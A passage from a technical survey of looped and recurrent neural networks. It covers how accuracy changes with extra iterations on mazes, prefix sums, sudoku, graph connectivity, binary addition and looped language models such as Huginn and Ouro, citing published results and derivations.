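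The table shows the highest accuracy that each version reached at any number of iterations:

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59 × 59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive loss only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recall only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall accounts for most of the difference on strings and mazes. In chess, peak accuracy doesn't show the benefit of using both, because the other versions lost accuracy after about 70 iterations. The averages exclude networks that scored below 99% on their own training data, including about half of the chess networks.

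With both remedies, the network performed best after 237 iterations on 512-bit strings and after 984 on 59 × 59 mazes. It could not have solved the strings in 30 iterations, because the last output bit depends on the first input bit, 511 positions away. Each iteration has five convolutional layers, and each layer passes information one position, so covering that distance takes at least about 100 iterations.

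The maze network solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201 when run for 2,000 iterations, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. It also solved an 801 × 801 maze in 20,000 iterations, more than 600 times the number used in training.

Bansal and colleagues then let a network work on one maze for 50 iterations and replaced its hidden state with one from a different maze. Networks with both remedies still solved the original maze almost every time, while networks without recall never did. Erasing the hidden state instead gave similar results. So with recall, the final answer depended on the input and hardly at all on the earlier hidden state.

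### The same end from any start

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* that path independence makes extra iterations useful. A network is path independent if, for a given input, it ends up in the same state or the same repeating cycle from every starting state.

Their simplest examples are updates of a single number. The update x → x + 1 is path dependent because the result depends on the starting value and the number of steps. The update x → (x + 1)/2 is path independent. Starting from 0 it gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and starting from 9 it gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5. Both sequences approach 1, so running extra steps does no harm.

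Anil and colleagues measure path independence in a trained network by running it twice on the same input, first from its normal starting state and then from the final state it reached on a different input. The score is the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Across many networks for prefix sums and mazes, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate in long runs.

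They also searched for the worst possible starting states. A maze network with a score of 0.32 solved 87% of 13 × 13 mazes from its normal starting state, but none from the worst ones. A network with a score of 1.00 solved all of them in both cases.

A correlation could have another cause, so Anil and colleagues changed path independence directly. They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks and started half of each training batch from random noise. This raised both the path-independence score and the accuracy on longer strings, as did varying the number of iterations in training. Training the networks to reach different end states from different starts lowered both.

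The score also helps with single problems. If a network gives different results from different starting states, its answer is more likely to be wrong, and the user can check this without knowing the right answer. It is less safe to infer that an answer is right because the results agree, since a network that ignores its input and always ends in the same state is perfectly path independent and useless. Anil and colleagues therefore limit their hypothesis to networks that have learned the training problems.

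### Mazes that are hard in another way

Mazes can be made harder in ways other than size. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the best maze network from each group, which they call DT-Net (Bansal's) and PI-Net (Anil's). Both had trained on 9 × 9 mazes without loops, where the start always had only one open neighbour.

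The earlier results also held on larger mazes of the same kind. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 × 99. PI-Net did nearly as well on mazes up to 59 × 59 but worse on larger ones, and its accuracy was the same after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000.

The networks did worse when the start could have several open neighbours. On 9 × 9 mazes, the size used in training, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. When Knutson and colleagues removed some walls so that the mazes contained loops, both networks' accuracy fell rapidly. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations on these mazes did not improve its accuracy.

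DT-Net's failures on loops suggest that it learned a simple method called dead-end filling. Each round of this method blocks every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the end, which shortens every dead end by one square. In a maze without loops, only the route is eventually left, and further rounds change nothing. A loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it in place and the answer is wrong however many rounds it runs. On 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the mistakes.

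Even so, DT-Net has learned the method only approximately. Dead-end filling works when the start has several neighbours, and DT-Net often fails there.

Training on more varied mazes did not produce a general method. When the 9 × 9 training mazes included even a few loops, overall accuracy on the test mazes rose sharply, but the retrained networks became worse at extrapolating to larger sizes. Knutson and colleagues could no longer match the networks' behaviour to any known algorithm.

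They also examined where the hidden state ends up. PI-Net always settled at a fixed point, yet it failed on some 69 × 69 mazes. DT-Net usually alternated between two states, as it did on 98 of 100 mazes of size 59 × 59, but its answers were still right because the output head turned both states into the same picture. So whether the hidden state settles does not show whether the answer is correct.

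DT-Net's behaviour also makes it harder to decide when to stop. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) stop a looped transformer once its hidden state converges, which lets it run more iterations on harder puzzles. A simple convergence rule would never stop a network that keeps jumping between two states.

### What a usable fixed point needs

Recall does not always prevent overthinking. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a small looped network for puzzles, receives its input again at every step. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that its accuracy on very hard sudokus still fell from 62.2% after 468 layers of computation to 58.1% after 1,872. A network that carries forward a weighted summary of its earlier states, instead of only the latest one, reached 90.9% over the same range. *Loop, Think,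 & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped transformers stopped improving on reasoning tasks after about 15 iterations and eventually got worse.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) gives three conditions for running such a network indefinitely. The network needs a fixed point that attracts nearby states, or small rounding errors will push it away from that point. The fixed point must depend on the input, or every problem will get the same answer. And many settings of the weights must produce such a fixed point, or training is unlikely to find one.

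Networks without recall have trouble with the second condition. Suppose the hidden state consists of N numbers and each iteration applies the function f. A fixed point satisfies

$$f(x) - x = 0$$

which is N equations in N unknowns. Labovich proves, under a mild assumption, that for almost every choice of weights each solution is isolated, with no other fixed point close to it. The fixed points are therefore countable, which means that one could number them in a list. An exception is the function that leaves every state unchanged, but a tiny alteration, such as multiplying every number by 0.999, leaves only one fixed point.

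Without recall, the weights alone determine this list of fixed points, and the input only sets the starting state, which decides which one the network reaches. For example, repeating the update x → tanh(2x) takes every positive number to about 0.96 and every negative number to about −0.96. With recall, the fixed point can vary continuously with the input. Repeating x → (x + b)/2, where b is the input, takes any starting number to b.

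A countable list could still be long enough in principle, since 32-bit strings have only 2³² possible answers. The greater difficulty is learning to choose from the list. Near an attracting fixed point, each iteration eventually shrinks small differences by some factor ρ below 1. If ρ is 0.9, a small change in the starting state shrinks to about 10⁻²³ of its original size after 500 iterations, leaving almost no training signal about how the answer should depend on the input. If ρ is above 1, this signal persists, but almost every nearby state moves away from the fixed point.

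With recall, the input acts again at every iteration, so its effect does not die out. If A describes how the next state responds to the current one, and B how it responds to the input x₀, then a small change in the input moves the fixed point x* by

$$\frac{dx^*}{dx_0} = (I - A)^{-1} B$$

In the example (x + b)/2, A and B are both ½, so the fixed point moves by exactly as much as b.

Outer normalisation makes the first and third conditions easier to satisfy. After every iteration, the network rescales its hidden state to a standard size. If an iteration triples a small deviation but makes the whole state four times as large, rescaling leaves the deviation at three quarters of its former size. In one sudoku network, Labovich found that each iteration multiplied deviations by 0.96. Without the normalisation step, it would have multiplied them by 5.59 at the same states.

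Where the recalled input enters also matters. In external recall, the network mixes the input into the hidden state itself. In internal recall, the old state passes through unchanged and the input affects only what the block adds to it. For a hidden state of one number and no outer normalisation, these designs multiply a small deviation by

$$\text{external: } g(1+h) \qquad\qquad \text{internal: } 1+gh$$

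where g is the weight given to the old state in the mixture and h is the block's response to that mixture. Suppose g is 0.5. External recall is stable when h is between −3 and 1, and internal recall when h is between −4 and 0. A block that does very little has an h near 0, which is well inside the first range but at the edge of the second. In Labovich's sudoku tests, networks with internal recall and no outer normalisation never settled on any of the puzzles examined.

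### Accuracy after 500 iterations

Labovich trained small transformers with a single repeated layer for up to 30 iterations, then ran them for 500 on harder problems. The prefix-sum networks trained on 32 bits and faced 512. For sudoku, the harder puzzles were the fifth that make a standard solver backtrack most often. For chess, they were puzzles rated 1600 to 2000, while the training puzzles were rated below 1600. The table gives the best average accuracy over ten training runs for each kind of network:

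| Network | Prefix sums | Sudoku | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 separate layers, no loop | not compared | 0.2% | 40.5% |
| Loop without recall | 0% | 8.5% | 17.2% |
| Loop with recall, no outer normalisation | 95.6% | 21.3% | 36.8% |
| Loop with recall and outer normalisation | 99.9% | 34.7% | 41.3% |

On all three tasks, the looped networks rank in an order that fits the theory. But each figure is the best result from several designs and learning rates, and the results varied widely. The design that averaged 99.9% on prefix sums averaged only 28.9% at ten times the learning rate. In chess, the looped network barely beat a network with 15 separate layers, though it used far fewer parameters. A higher-rated chess puzzle may require different knowledge rather than more rounds of the same procedure.

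Longer strings test how a model encodes positions as well as its ability to iterate. Labovich's transformer had to restrict attention to a window of five bits because its usual position encoding failed on strings longer than those in training. To avoid this, *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the input the same size and changes only how many steps a problem needs.

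The networks ran for 16 iterations in training and up to 128 in testing. Part of the training objective penalised movement of the hidden state in the last iteration, which teaches the network to settle. On sudokus with more empty squares than in training, accuracy rose from 19% at 16 iterations to 34% with more iterations. Without the penalty, the hidden state drifted and accuracy was 3%. On adding 32-bit numbers with long carries, the accuracy of a different design that did not clearly settle fell from 95% at 32 iterations to 5% at 128.

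### Settling on a wrong answer

Viakhirev and colleagues also prove when more iterations can no longer change an answer. The answer is final if the distances the hidden state will move in all future iterations add up to less than its distance to the nearest state with a different answer. For example, if the next movement is 0.01 and each later one is 0.9 times the one before, the total is 0.1. Overthinking then cannot change the answer if the nearest state with a different answer is more than 0.1 away.

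The proof does not show that the answer is correct. In the same experiments, a version without connections along sudoku's rows, columns and boxes settled more strongly than any other version but solved nothing. Among Labovich's sudoku networks, one settled on four of five sample puzzles but solved none of the hard ones, while another settled on only two of five and solved 37% of the hard ones. Five puzzles are too few to estimate how often either network settles, but they show that settling does not guarantee a correct answer.

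Forcing a network to converge can even remove useful computation. Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, describe a looped transformer that moves its hidden state some fraction of the way towards the input before every iteration. They prove that if this fraction is large enough, the network has one fixed point and reaches it from any starting state. But as the fraction approaches 1, each iteration discards nearly everything computed so far and restarts from the input, so the result is hardly better than a single pass.

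Value iteration and UCT with exact rules are guaranteed to converge to the correct values. Proving that a learned update converges doesn't show that it converges to the right answer, and so far researchers have had to test that. Their tests may miss a whole class of problems, as the earlier maze tests missed mazes with loops.

On mazes, explicit search with exact rules also takes far less computation than the recurrent network. A 201 × 201 maze without loops has 20,401 open squares, and breadth-first search visits each of them at most once. It finds a shortest route in every maze that has one, with or without loops. The network of Bansal and colleagues uses roughly 245 trillion multiplications to run 2,000 iterations on a 201 × 201 maze without loops, and it solved 74% of these mazes. The network's advantage is that nobody had to program the rules of a maze or a search procedure.

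A looped network can recover some of the reliability of search if a program can check its answers. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) describes a looped network that has a fixed point whatever its weights, but settles on a stable wrong grid for a few sudokus. The paper proposes checking each grid against the rules of sudoku and restarting the network if the grid breaks them. Restarting can help only if a different starting state leads to a different answer. A fully path-independent network reaches the same wrong grid after every restart, whereas a search with exact rules can reject a wrong candidate and continue with untried branches.

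## Graph connectivity: a looped transformer whose useful depth can be calculated

Some of the networks in the previous section lost accuracy when they ran for too many iterations (or loops), and the limit could be found only by testing. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this limit for a much simpler network, along with what training produces and how many loops a harder problem needs.

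### The task and the block

A graph is a set of nodes, with edges that join some pairs of them. The network receives the edges and must decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them. Its answer counts as correct only if every pair is right. Longer paths, such as the 15 edges between the ends of a 16-node chain, make the task harder.

The input is a table P with one row and one column per node. Each entry P(i, j) can be read as the probability that a random walker at node i moves to node j in one step. On a chain, the walker moves to each neighbour with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays where it is. The power Pᵐ gives the probabilities after m steps. After many steps, the walker is equally likely to be at any node it can reach and is never at any other, so a high power of P solves the task.

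The repeated block is an attention layer without most of its usual parts. It starts from H₀ = P and computes

$$H_{t+1} = \mathcal{N}\big( (H_t W H_t^{\top})\, H_t V \big)$$

The expression in the inner brackets gives each pair of nodes an attention score by comparing their rows. Multiplying by the last H then gives each node a weighted sum of all the rows. W and V are the learned weights, which are the same in every loop, and 𝒩 rescales each row to sum to 1.

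If W and V leave their inputs unchanged, the block computes H³, because H is symmetric. One loop turns P into P³, the next gives P⁹, and t loops give P to the power 3ᵗ. The reach therefore triples with every loop and covers 729 steps of the walk after six, whereas each loop of the convolutional maze networks extended their reach by a fixed number of squares.

### Why training leaves a small bias

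Training can lead a looped network to a known algorithm. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves this for a related network that learns to find the main direction of variation in a set of data. Yang and colleagues prove that their block also learns almost the right procedure, but with a slight bias. Under their assumptions, the effect of W and V comes down to one number, γ, and the state after t loops is

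$$H_t = \gamma^{e_t} P^{3^t} + (1-\gamma^{e_t})\,E, \qquad e_t = \frac{3^t-1}{2}$$

Every entry of E is 1/N, where N is the number of nodes. The walk would converge to E if all the nodes were connected. With γ = 1 the block computes only the walk, and with γ below 1 it also mixes in some of E.

Training prefers a small amount of E because it stops after K loops, when the walker has not yet spread out quite evenly. Mixing in E reduces the remaining unevenness, but it also blurs the difference between separate parts of the graph. If q is the share of the walk in the output after K loops, the training loss is

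$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\kappa(1-q)^2 + \delta_K q^2\right]$$

Here κ is the average number of separate parts, minus one, and δ_K is the squared error that remains after 3ᴷ steps. Setting the derivative to zero gives q = κ/(κ + δ_K). Both q and γ are below 1 unless the remaining error is zero.

At the training depth this bias slightly reduces the error. But each further loop cubes the walk's share and multiplies it by γ once more. The exponent of γ is 13 after three loops, 364 after six and 88,573 after 11. Eventually H almost equals E, and the network classifies every pair of nodes as connected. The block has no recall, and this fixed point is the same for every graph.

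A block with γ exactly 1 would never make this mistake, and one can build it without training by setting W and V to the identity matrix. The upper limit on useful depth in this model therefore comes from training.

### The lower and upper limits

To read out the network's answer, Yang and colleagues divide the entry for each pair of nodes by the geometric mean of the two nodes' diagonal entries. They count the pair as connected if this score is above a threshold τ.

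Too few loops miss real connections. Let s be the number of nodes in the largest connected part, and let ρ be the factor by which the slowest-fading unevenness of the walk shrinks at each step. After m steps, every entry for a connected pair is within ρᵐ of 1/s or better, so the score is at least (1/s − ρᵐ)/(1/s + ρᵐ). This is above τ if the number of loops T satisfies

$$3^T > \frac{\ln\left[s(1+\tau)/(1-\tau)\right]}{-\ln\rho}$$

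Too many loops create false connections. The score for two unconnected nodes comes entirely from E, and it stays below τ if

$$3^T < 1 + \frac{3^K-1}{\ln(1+\delta_K/\kappa)}\,\ln\left(1+\frac{\tau N}{(1-\tau)s}\right)$$

The lower limit depends only on the test graph and the threshold, while the upper limit also depends on training. Yang and colleagues call the range between them the extrapolation window.

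### Short chains in training, long chains in the test

In their main example, they train the block with three loops on 32 nodes arranged in eight chains of four. They then test it on 32 nodes arranged in two chains of 16, with a threshold of 0.5.

The training graphs have eight parts, so κ is 7. After 27 steps, the remaining error δ₃ is about 0.00155. The walk's share q is therefore 7/7.00155, or 0.99978, and γ is the 13th root of that, about 0.999983.

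For a chain of 16 nodes, ρ is 0.9904. The lower limit is ln 48/0.00965, or about 401 steps, which means more than 5.46 loops. The upper limit is about 129,000 steps, or 10.71 loops. The formulas therefore guarantee a correct answer with six to ten loops. Calculating the scores directly gives a slightly wider range:

| Loops | Steps of the walk | Score for the two ends of a chain | Score for nodes in different chains | Answer |
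|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 0.09 | 0.00 | misses connections |
| 5 | 243 | 0.68 | 0.00 | correct |
| 6 | 729 | 1.00 | 0.00 | correct |
| 9 | 19,683 | 1.00 | 0.08 | correct |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.00 | 0.25 | correct |
| 11 | 177,147 | 1.00 | 0.64 | false connections |

Five loops also work, because the lower limit comes from a worst-case bound. Yang and colleagues report perfect recovery with six loops, which agrees with the calculation. They also write in their introduction that fewer or more loops fail, but this is true only of four or fewer and of 11 or more. Their formulas guarantee success with seven to ten loops.

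### What deeper training changes

Each extra training loop roughly cubes the error left in each chain, so going from three training loops to four raises the upper limit from 10.7 to 27.3 test loops. With two training loops, the upper limit is 4.5, below the lower limit, so no number of test loops solves the test graph. After four test loops the ends of a chain score only 0.26, and after five the separate chains already score above 0.7.

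What matters is how many training loops there are relative to the difficulty of the training graphs. Yang and colleagues show this on 8,192 nodes by recording the longest chains each network could solve, at the best single number of test loops:

| Nodes per training chain | Training loops | Longest chains solved |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 18 |
| 13 | 4 | 56 |
| 13 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 6 | 4,096 (the longest tested) |
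| 21 | 5 | 96 |
| 34 | 5 | 56 |
| 56 | 5 | 31 |

With five training loops, longer training chains made the network worse. The network trained on 56-node chains could not solve even chains of that length, because five loops left too much error and training produced a larger bias to compensate.

Transformers with separate layers have a similar problem. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle paths of at most 3ᴸ edges. If too many training graphs exceed this limit, the network learns a shortcut and guesses that two nodes are connected when both have many neighbours. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random graphs was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but it failed on nearly all graphs made of two ten-node chains, even though two layers are enough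 for those chains in principle. Networks trained only on graphs within the limit learned the real algorithm instead.

More training loops also make the block harder to train. When Yang and colleagues started γ at about 0.96, networks with four training loops worked well, but those with six or eight stayed near their initial loss. After four loops the walk's share of the output is 0.96⁴⁰, or about 0.2. After six it is 0.96³⁶⁴, less than a millionth, which leaves almost no information about the graph for training to use. With ten times as much computation and a standard training method, six loops also worked, but eight still did not. All three loop counts worked when γ started at 0.999, though a block with that starting value already does well without training.

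### What the simplifications leave out

The proof requires attention without the usual softmax step, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The block also has no feed-forward layers or residual connection. Training is idealised too, using the exact average over all possible training graphs and continuing until γ stops changing. In each of W and V, all diagonal entries start equal, as do all off-diagonal entries, and training preserves this symmetry. A normal transformer can fail in many other ways.

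Yang and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions by training all 32,768 entries of W and V on small batches of graphs. The networks still solved graphs harder than those they were trained on. Yang and colleagues kept the idealised training for random graphs. There, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of test loops increased, and the range of loop counts that worked was wider than the guaranteed range.

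Numerical precision is another limit. In the example with four training loops, γ differs from 1 by only about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Numbers just below 1 in the common 32-bit format are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding errors would probably make the answer wrong before the 27th loop. In several experiments, Yang and colleagues used far more precise arithmetic than neural networks normally use.

As in the mazes, breadth-first search needs far less computation than the network, which uses about 786,000 multiplications for six loops on 32 nodes. Calculating the window is still useful because it shows exactly how a bias too small to notice in training can cause overthinking. Nobody has shown that such a bias causes overthinking in the maze networks.

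### The same training with different results

In the connectivity model, training always leads to the same γ. Ordinary looped transformers are much less consistent, as Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*. They trained the same network 32 times to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. In tests on numbers of 20 to 60 digits, some runs stayed accurate on much longer numbers than they had trained on, while others with similar training accuracy failed soon after 20 digits.

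Neither the starting weights nor the order of the training examples alone explains the differences between runs. In one version, trained with one loop per digit, accuracy on long numbers had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across runs, averaged over the test lengths. When Kuo and colleagues fixed either the weights or the order, the standard deviation was about 16 points. Transformers without loops varied by less than one point, but their accuracy fell sharply on long numbers.

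If a 15-digit sum always gets 15 loops in training, the network's answer only has to be correct after the 15th, and it may be wrong one loop earlier or later. Kuo and colleagues therefore randomly varied the number of loops by up to five more or fewer. They also tested a learned stopping rule. After each loop, a small extra layer computes a probability of stopping there from the average hidden state. Training samples a stopping point from these probabilities, trains the network on its answer at that point only, and rewards the extra layer when the error is small. Another term in the objective keeps the choice partly random.

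The table shows average accuracy on 20 to 60 digits. The "best depth" column uses the number of loops that works best for each problem, which requires knowing the right answer. The next column uses a number of loops that each method can set without that answer.

| Loops in training | Accuracy at the best depth | Accuracy at the method's own depth | Standard deviation across runs, best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
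| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| Equal to the number of digits | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| Number of digits, varied by up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned stopping rule | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

Random variation raised the accuracy that a user could obtain from 14.3% to 29.6%, and accuracy at the best depth by about nine points. The answer also became less sensitive to the exact number of loops, and the gap between the two accuracy columns shrank from 7.8 points to 1.3. The randomness is not essential. When Kuo and colleagues instead corrected the answers at all nearby depths in every training step, the standard deviation fell further, to 3.9 points, though accuracy was about three points lower.

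*Loop, Think, & Generalize* also supports varying the number of loops during training. In its experiments on chains of facts, networks trained with a random number of loops extrapolated better than those trained with a fixed number.

### How far learned stopping helps

Even with the learned rule, average accuracy stayed above 90% only up to 30 digits. The rule is also sensitive to the strength of the term that keeps it random. Without that term, the rule settled on a small, nearly fixed number of loops, and accuracy at the best depth fell from 45.0% to 12.5%. When the term was 100 times stronger, accuracy was 31.4%.

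The learned rule again had the highest accuracy and the smallest differences between runs on two other tasks, checking nested brackets and listing the distinct symbols in a sequence. Consistent training can also produce the same poor procedure in every run. On copying a sequence, the learned rule's runs were just as consistent, but its accuracy at its own depth was only 41.3%, compared with 54.4% for random variation.

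A learned stopping rule affects both when the network stops and which loops training corrects. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) separated these effects on arithmetic problems with up to ten operations. They trained some networks to reduce the error after each of six loops, giving each loop's error a fixed weight, and added a stopping rule only afterwards. Simple rules, such as stopping once the network is confident enough in its answer, often matched or beat learned ones. The learned rules seemed to do worse mainly because training them together with the network had made its intermediate states less useful.

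### More training loops than the task seems to need

While Kuo and colleagues varied how training uses its loops, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of loops from 1 to 48 in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*. Their task uses sequences of 12 symbols. Starting from the last symbol, the network finds that symbol's most recent earlier occurrence and jumps to the position just after it. After four such jumps, it outputs the symbol it has reached.

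The training set contained only sequences in which the positions visited add up to an even number. On new even-total sequences, accuracy was already close to 100% with about two loops. On odd-total sequences, it kept rising until about 44 loops, on average over eight runs. Both kinds need four jumps, so the odd-total sequences are unfamiliar rather than harder, and the result does not show that extra training loops help with longer problems. Running 44 loops also takes 22 times as much computation as running two.

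Xue and colleagues explain the gain partly by the fact that repeating one step rules out some wrong solutions. Suppose the right rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, and training shows only the first two cases. A network that can represent any rule in a single pass could send 2 anywhere. If it has to apply the same step four times, only the right answer remains:

- Sending 2 to 1 would mean that four identical steps swap 1 and 2. But an even number of identical steps can't swap two points.
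- Sending 2 to itself would leave 1 outside any cycle. But four identical steps on three points always end on a cycle, so 0 could not end at 1.

Even here, adding steps does not always help, because the swap becomes possible again with five steps. With three steps, the network can't represent the right rule. Xue and colleagues prove that for some larger sets of points, most large numbers of steps leave only the right rule.

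They found the same pattern when they trained a small language model to find the roots of polynomials. Raising the limit on reasoning during training above 256 tokens did not improve accuracy on new polynomial problems. Accuracy on a different kind of arithmetic problem kept rising up to 4,096 tokens, the largest limit they tried. This gain came from training, because it appeared even when the models trained with lower limits could also write 4,096 tokens in the test.

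The best number of training loops still depends on the task and the method. In binary addition, Kuo and colleagues raised the maximum number of loops for their learned stopping rule from five to ten, and accuracy at the best depth rose from 26.3% to 48.7%. With a maximum of 20, accuracy was slightly lower, at 45.0%.

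## Language models: looping hidden layers against searching over text

Binary addition and graph connectivity have known procedures, and longer problems need more rounds of them. Most questions people ask a language model have no such procedure. The model can still use more computation on them by looping its hidden layers before it produces each token, writing out its reasoning, or searching over several written lines of reasoning using a scorer. So far, researchers have mostly studied looping in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

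### Huginn: training with a random number of iterations

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn, on 800 billion tokens. It has three parts:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The prelude P has two layers and turns the text x into an array e. The core R has four layers and runs r times, starting from random noise s₀. It receives e at every iteration, so the design has recall. The coda C has two layers and turns the last state into a probability for each possible next token. With 32 iterations, the computation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

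The number of iterations in training is random and averages about 32, with most draws below the average and a few far above it. To save memory, training backpropagates through only the last eight iterations. The starting state is also random, so the core has to reach a good answer from many different states, which encourages path independence.

Two earlier training runs failed. In one, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the core learned to ignore its previous state, so the model predicted text no better with 32 iterations than with one. The successful run normalised the hidden state at more points and used a much lower learning rate.

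The table gives Huginn's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests where guessing scores 25%. SciQ covers science facts, HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of a text, ARC has harder school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions in many subjects.

| Iterations | SciQ | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 43.5% | 28.0% | 23.4% | 1,327 |
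| 8 | 92.1% | 58.5% | 35.2% | 25.3% | 726 |
| 16 | 93.9% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 31.3% | 380 |
| 32 | 93.5% | 65.2% | 38.2% | 31.4% | 201 |

Recalling a fact takes few iterations, while accuracy on MMLU stays at chance until after the eighth. Huginn gains most on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, where it solves none with one iteration and 42% with 32. The useful number of iterations also depends on the prompt. On ARC, accuracy levels off after 8 to 12 iterations with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 or more.

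Running Huginn far beyond its usual training depth barely changed its accuracy. A version with averaged weights solved 46.9% of GSM8K problems with 32 iterations and 47.2% with 64. On ARC, accuracy was 37.9% with 32 iterations and 37.4% with 1,024. The maze networks gained from hundreds of extra iterations because their test mazes had longer routes, but ARC questions don't get longer in this way.

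Geiping and colleagues also trained a model that had the same number of parameters as Huginn, their looped model, but ran its core only once. After 180 billion tokens of training each, this model solved 2% of GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 10%. The comparison favours looping because Huginn used far more computation per token, about as much as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an open model of that size, is a fairer comparison. After 800 billion tokens each, OLMo 2 solved 32% of GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 42%, but OLMo 2 scored 59% on MMLU and Huginn scored 31%. Huginn's training data contained an unusually large share of mathematics and code, which may explain its lead on GSM8K.

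### Ouro: more reasoning, but no more facts

One would expect the gap on MMLU if a model needs parameters to store facts, because looping adds none. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* by training small models to memorise invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times.

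Looping did help models combine what they knew. In another test, models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, modulo 23, without writing intermediate results. On expressions with 24 operations, three layers run four times scored 92%. Twelve separate layers, which use the same amount of computation, scored 35%, and three layers run once scored 11%. On expressions with ten operations, the looped network led the 12 separate layers by only four points.

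Zhu and colleagues then trained Ouro, a pair of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times. The researchers began with eight loops but halved the number when training became unstable. On most tests, the two models match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. This saves memory rather than computation, because running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as many operations as running 5.6 billion once.

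A learned exit gate can reduce computation by stopping the loop early. On MMLU, the smaller model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops and 67% with all four.

Unlike Huginn, Ouro has no recall. The table shows Ouro's accuracy when it runs more than the four loops used in its later training. The reasoning versions had extra training on long written solutions. OlympiadBench consists of competition problems in mathematics and science.

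| Loops | 1.4B base, MMLU | 2.6B base, MMLU | 1.4B reasoning, OlympiadBench | 2.6B reasoning, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 74.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 66.8% | 39.3% |

The base models overthink only slightly, but the larger reasoning model loses almost half its accuracy. One possible cause is that the extra loops do a little damage at each token, which adds up over a long solution. If they caused a fatal mistake once in 10,000 tokens, 39% of 5,000-token solutions would contain one. But the smaller reasoning model also writes long solutions and loses only about five points, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

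### Why some models tolerate extra loops

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared how well each iteration of eight looped models, including Huginn and four versions of Ouro, predicted the next token of a prompt. The models without recall predicted best at or before their training depth. For example, the score of the base version of Ouro-1.4B fell from 60.5% to 58.0% when it ran for two extra loops. The models with recall improved and then levelled off.

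Random noise separated the models with recall from those without it even more clearly. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise four times as large as the starting state, every model without recall produced broken or unrelated text. Noise 50 times as large had little effect on the models with recall, which could read the prompt again at the next iteration.

This is good evidence that recall protects a model against noise, but weak evidence that it prevents overthinking. The models with recall had also trained with random starting states and random numbers of iterations, and either could have made them stable. The tests also used no more iterations than the models averaged in training.

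Later results suggest that a model can avoid overthinking without gaining anything from running more loops than it was trained with. *dLoop* (2026) describes a language model that fills in many tokens at once and trains with up to three extra loops. With four or five, it solved about 78% of GSM8K problems, close to its accuracy with three, but ran more slowly. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) changes how each loop adds to the hidden state. When a small model ran for up to twice its trained number of loops, its prediction loss rose by 0.06, compared with 0.45 for a plain loop.

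Training a model with more loops can make its accuracy peak at a later loop. *SanSi* (2026) reports that a model trained with four loops scored 70.8% after the fourth loop and 69.6% after the eighth. A model trained with eight loops scored 72.0% after the eighth and 70.1% after the 16th. On problems with more steps than those in training, running 16 loops gave almost the same accuracy as running eight.

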